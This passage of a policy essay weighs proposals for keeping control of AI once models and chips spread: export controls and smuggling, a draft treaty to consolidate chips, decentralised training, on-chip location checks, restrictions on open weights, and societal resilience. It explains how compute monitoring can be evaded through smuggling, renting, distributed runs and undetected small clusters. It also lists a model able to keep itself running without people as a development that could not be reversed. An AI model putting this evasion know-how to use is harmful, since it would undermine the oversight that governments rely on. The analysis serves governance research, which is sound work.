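Enforcement should be easier for the large servers that hold AI chips than for missile parts. SemiAnalysis puts the average price of the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia at \$350,000 to \$450,000, about 30 to 40 times the average shipment to Russia in the Trade Integrity Project's data. Few companies design the chips or build the servers, and they have far fewer customers to track than a seller of two-dollar chips. A developer also needs many servers at once. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would fill 256 eight-chip servers, which would cost around \$100 million at those prices. Banks, suppliers and power companies could notice a project of that size, but the large number of AI chips smuggled into China shows that they often fail to notice or choose not to act.

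A control that raises prices without blocking purchases also hurts an AI developer much more than an arms maker. A buyer's total costs rise by roughly the premium multiplied by the controlled good's share of those costs. If chips make up 1% of the cost of a missile, a 300% premium adds 3% to that cost. At leading AI companies, chips and computing time make up more than half of spending. If chips were half of a developer's costs, the 50% to 100% premium on smuggled AI chips in China would add 25% to 50% to its total costs.

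Gaming cards and small AI computers are closer to the Russian case. They cost a few thousand dollars or less, shops sell them to anyone, and one machine is enough to run a modest open-weight model. Russia has already obtained some Nvidia products this way. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which NV (2026) summarised. That is less than a twentieth of the \$2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case, though Russian demand may also have been smaller.

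More than 300 companies, in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, supplied the products, and most made only one shipment. Investigators have found Nvidia components in Russian missiles and drones, according to UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026). A control on small AI machines would have to stop nearly all sellers like these before their first sale, because someone who wants to run a published model at home needs only one machine.

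## Proposals for keeping control after models and hardware have spread

Governments can't take back published weights, and the controls on Russia show how hard it is to keep cheap hardware from a determined buyer. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) warned early that AI policy rested on a "Big Compute" assumption that dangerous models would always need large, visible clusters. Kembery expected small, decentralised and open-weight models to make this assumption outdated. Proposals since then differ mainly in what they would control: where AI chips operate, what the chips can report, who can use a model, or how much damage a freely available model can do.

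### Moving AI chips into monitored data centres

The most ambitious proposal is to gather nearly all AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, before the chips spread too widely to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, so they want to halt AI development, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

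The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Within 120 days, every member would register all clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, and move them into declared facilities. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, using at most 10²³ operations.

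The training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are very strict. Under them, DeepSeek could not have trained V3, and OpenAI could not have trained its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training. Two of those four would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, close to what a leading model takes in 2026.

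*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, argues that governments should prepare now even if they don't yet want to halt anything, because they could lose the option. The paper lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training algorithms; new kinds of AI, or large gains from longer inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can keep itself running without people |
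| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but the reasoning behind the top row is sound. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters.

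Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is. This is a good reason to take cheap precautions, such as keeping records of chip sales, but a weaker reason to take expensive ones, because the argument would apply in any year and doesn't indicate how much a government should spend.

### How long the treaty's limits would hold

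The draft's limit on clusters supports its limits on training. A legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would take only about 18 days to reach the lower training limit of 10²² operations, but five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% use and 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed.

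Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. If they became ten times as efficient each year, after two years the 18-day run would produce a model as good as one that had previously taken 10²⁴ operations. Barnett cites estimates that algorithms become 3 to 60 times as efficient each year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ did |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years 2 months |
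| 10 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1 year 1 month |

Members could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett concedes that the ban would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. Beyond the first few years, the treaty's success thus depends more on the research ban than on chip controls, although the ban would be much harder to verify.

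Finding the chips would also be hard. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. That is less than 0.2% of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, so even a very successful search could miss that many.

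The treaty would protect most current uses of AI in poorer countries but prevent those countries from developing much AI of their own. Work like Sunbird AI's Ugandan language models would need no permission, since further training on that scale takes less than a hundredth of the computation set as the lower limit. But the chips that India allotted to Sarvam AI for six months could perform about 19 times as much computation as the upper limit allows. Even a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would be powerful enough that it would have to be kept in a declared facility. Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips.

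Barnett recommends that governments start limiting direct chip sales to small buyers now and offer them cloud access instead. This would keep chips where they are easy to track, and renting suits many small organisations anyway. But it would also make a university in Kampala or Jakarta permanently dependent on a foreign company that could cut off its access. Scher and colleagues answer the general worry about concentrated power by arguing that, without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a serious point if superintelligence is near, but it does little to reassure a government whose main concern is that Washington and Beijing would both hold vetoes over its data centres.

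### Training across many sites

The case for consolidation depends on large training runs needing large clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways this could change. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet with nobody in overall charge. Both rely on methods that let each site work for longer before exchanging results.

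Distributed training by a large company is fairly easy to govern, because the company and its buildings are still visible. Decentralised training would be harder to detect, and also harder to stop because the other participants can carry on when one drops out.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest decentralised training run as of its publication in March 2026. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the draft treaty's upper limit. The model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Each participant needed at least eight B200s and so would have had to register under the treaty.

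*Agora* (2026) describes a training run on weaker hardware, in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as one on H100s in a single data centre. It used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, so the same network would need more than four years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so it would cover this project too, but inspectors would have to find the participants.

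In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the compute used for leading models. Internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the two would meet in a little over five years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. One of its comparisons is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. A network with Folding@home's peak computing power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. (Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the comparison is rough.)

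A run of that size would be far below the frontier but 20 times the treaty's upper limit and twice the European Union's systemic-risk threshold. Decentralised training is therefore a much bigger problem for a fixed limit than for a government trying to keep a rival behind. Kryś and colleagues point out that the largest companies can adopt any useful technique volunteers invent and will still have far more chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that distributed training could exceed the treaty's limits at modest cost, but that tracking chips' memory as well as their speed, together with whistleblower programmes and inspections, would restore oversight.

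### Checks built into chips

If chips could report where they are and what they are doing, governments would have less need to move them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how close each is to working. Five of the monitoring mechanisms show the range:

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
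| Measuring a site's electricity use | Usable now to find large sites, but not to tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research |

The mechanisms that are ready now are used to monitor chips from outside, and they depend on the cloud company's cooperation. A treaty between rivals would need checks inside the chip, which are the least developed. One is attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic proof of its hardware and the software it is running. Another is metering, which counts a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but its engineers built them for debugging, so a regulator could rely on them only if the chip's owner cooperates.

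Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, for a total of at least about five and a half years. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall about 400-fold in that time. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips. They think engineers could retrofit these in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

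Checking a chip's location is much easier than checking its work. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the chip's distance *d* cannot exceed

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between message and reply. A reply within four thousandths of a second proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm in this way that a chip is in or near Malaysia and not in China. A slow reply proves little, because network delays can also cause it. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

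The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, certificates from American-owned companies that keep control of their chips, or timed signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

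The bill is close to passing. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, apparently the same ones (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this year's.

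A location check would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a company in Beijing could use a chip that correctly reports it is in Johor. The bill is also much weaker than what Barnett wants, which is a chip that stops working unless it can prove where it is. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip.

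That restraint matters to foreign buyers, who may not want hardware that Washington can disable. If they feared this enough, they might wait for Huawei's chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would make American chips easier to buy, because officials who could see where chips were would have less reason to restrict whole countries. This is the best argument for such checks for Malaysia or Kenya, since a timed signal burdens an honest buyer far less than a licence. But the draft's list of accepted checks does not oblige officials to relax licensing in return. The list also favours American companies, because a firm such as Cassava could not certify its own chips and would need audits or signals. Signals would work well only if somebody ran trusted servers near its data centres.

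### Controlling models instead of chips

The United States showed in 2026 that it can restrict a closed model quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had described government access to new models before release as voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, reports the view that the result is licensing in practice. Enforcement was easy because each model ran on servers that one American company controlled.

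Published weights have no such company behind them, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains why the usual legal tools do not fit them. After the release of Kimi K3, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to the Entity List. A listing would stop American firms from selling restricted goods to Moonshot, but it would not stop Americans from downloading its model. Export rules generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely, much as they have excluded published encryption code since 2000. The emergency law behind most US sanctions exempts "informational materials", an exemption courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Courts might treat weights differently, but the government could not count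 on winning.

Governments have more power over services than over files. They could bar American cloud companies from hosting a model such as K3, or public bodies from buying it. This would affect many users, because K3 is too large for most of them to run themselves, but hosts in other countries could still offer it. Stout would instead require owners of closed models to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk to train a rival, since owners see the accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. This could slow open-model developers who rely on distillation, but it would not affect models already published.

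Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models could make matters worse. Gomes expects people who lose access to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, so the restrictions will reduce what officials can see by more than they reduce the risk. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

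This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, not that restrictions backfire. Suppose that a restriction ends a share *s* of risky use and that the rest becomes *k* times as dangerous because nobody is watching. Total risk falls if

(1 − *s*) × *k* < 1

A restriction that ended half of all risky use would increase the overall danger only if the other half became more than twice as dangerous. Gomes doesn't estimate how much risky use a restriction would end or how much more dangerous the rest would become. The argument is also weakest for the models it is meant to defend, which run on private computers. Nobody monitors them today, so driving their users underground would change little. The argument is stronger against restrictions on hosted models, because the company hosting them can see abuse and might no longer see it if users went underground.

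The argument about inequality is more persuasive. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with these processors, and all other countries had 52. Most countries therefore cannot train a large model, but they can adapt one with open weights, as Sunbird AI has done for Ugandan languages.

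Supporters of restrictions can reply that they would target only a few dangerous models and leave translation tools alone, but the same general-purpose model can be able both to reason in many languages and to attack computers. A short delay in publishing weights may be the best compromise. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 did very little harm to users in poorer countries. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but only if every leading developer agreed to it, including those in China.

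Gomes would rather let weights circulate freely and enforce the rules through the chips, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This approach would suit poorer countries better than a ban on open models. But it relies on the on-chip mechanisms that Ansari considers least mature, and replacing the chips already in use would take years.

### Using the lag to prepare

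The remaining proposal accepts that capabilities will spread and tries to limit the harm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

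The lag between closed and open models determines how much time defenders have under this approach. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, defenders can use it to find weaknesses before everybody has an equivalent. In cyber security, the shortest credible lag is about four months. A software company that issues fixes monthly could deliver four rounds in that time. Four months is far too short to replace old hospital equipment, develop and stockpile a vaccine, or pass a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders. Governments would have to start those projects before any model made them urgent.

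Restricting closed models can use up this time. When Anthropic's two models were withdrawn in June, defenders who relied on them lost almost three weeks, while developers of open models could keep working. A government that restricts a closed model for safety should therefore let trusted defenders, including some abroad, keep using it.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks are cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise that organisations change slowly, which seems to strengthen this objection. If hospitals and governments adapt slowly, they will also install defences slowly, while a small criminal group can act without a long approval process. Defenders of resilience can reply that the other proposals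 offer no protection against models that people have already downloaded, and that resilience doesn't depend on knowing which country or company will release the next one. Both points are right, so resilience is necessary whatever else governments do, but they don't show that it is enough against the worst biological risks.

Poorer countries can afford some of these defences. A web browser fix costs its maker the same however many people install it, so users in Nairobi benefit from work that a company in California has paid for. Screening DNA orders also protects people in countries without DNA suppliers. Stout argues that \$200-a-month subscriptions to leading closed models cannot protect billions of devices, and that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect fraudulent messages and review security records on that scale. In Uganda, \$200 is more than two months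 of economic output per person. Open models may therefore give poorer countries a defence they can afford, even though they also make attacks cheaper.

The model is only part of the cost, however. Somebody has to install the fixes, replace devices that no longer receive them and respond when an attack succeeds. The shortages of knowledge and money that slow AI adoption in developing countries would slow this work too. Vaccines are harder still to provide, because a dose used in one country is not available to another. If rich countries choose to rely on resilience, poorer ones will face the same published models with fewer technicians and smaller stockpiles unless somebody else helps to pay.
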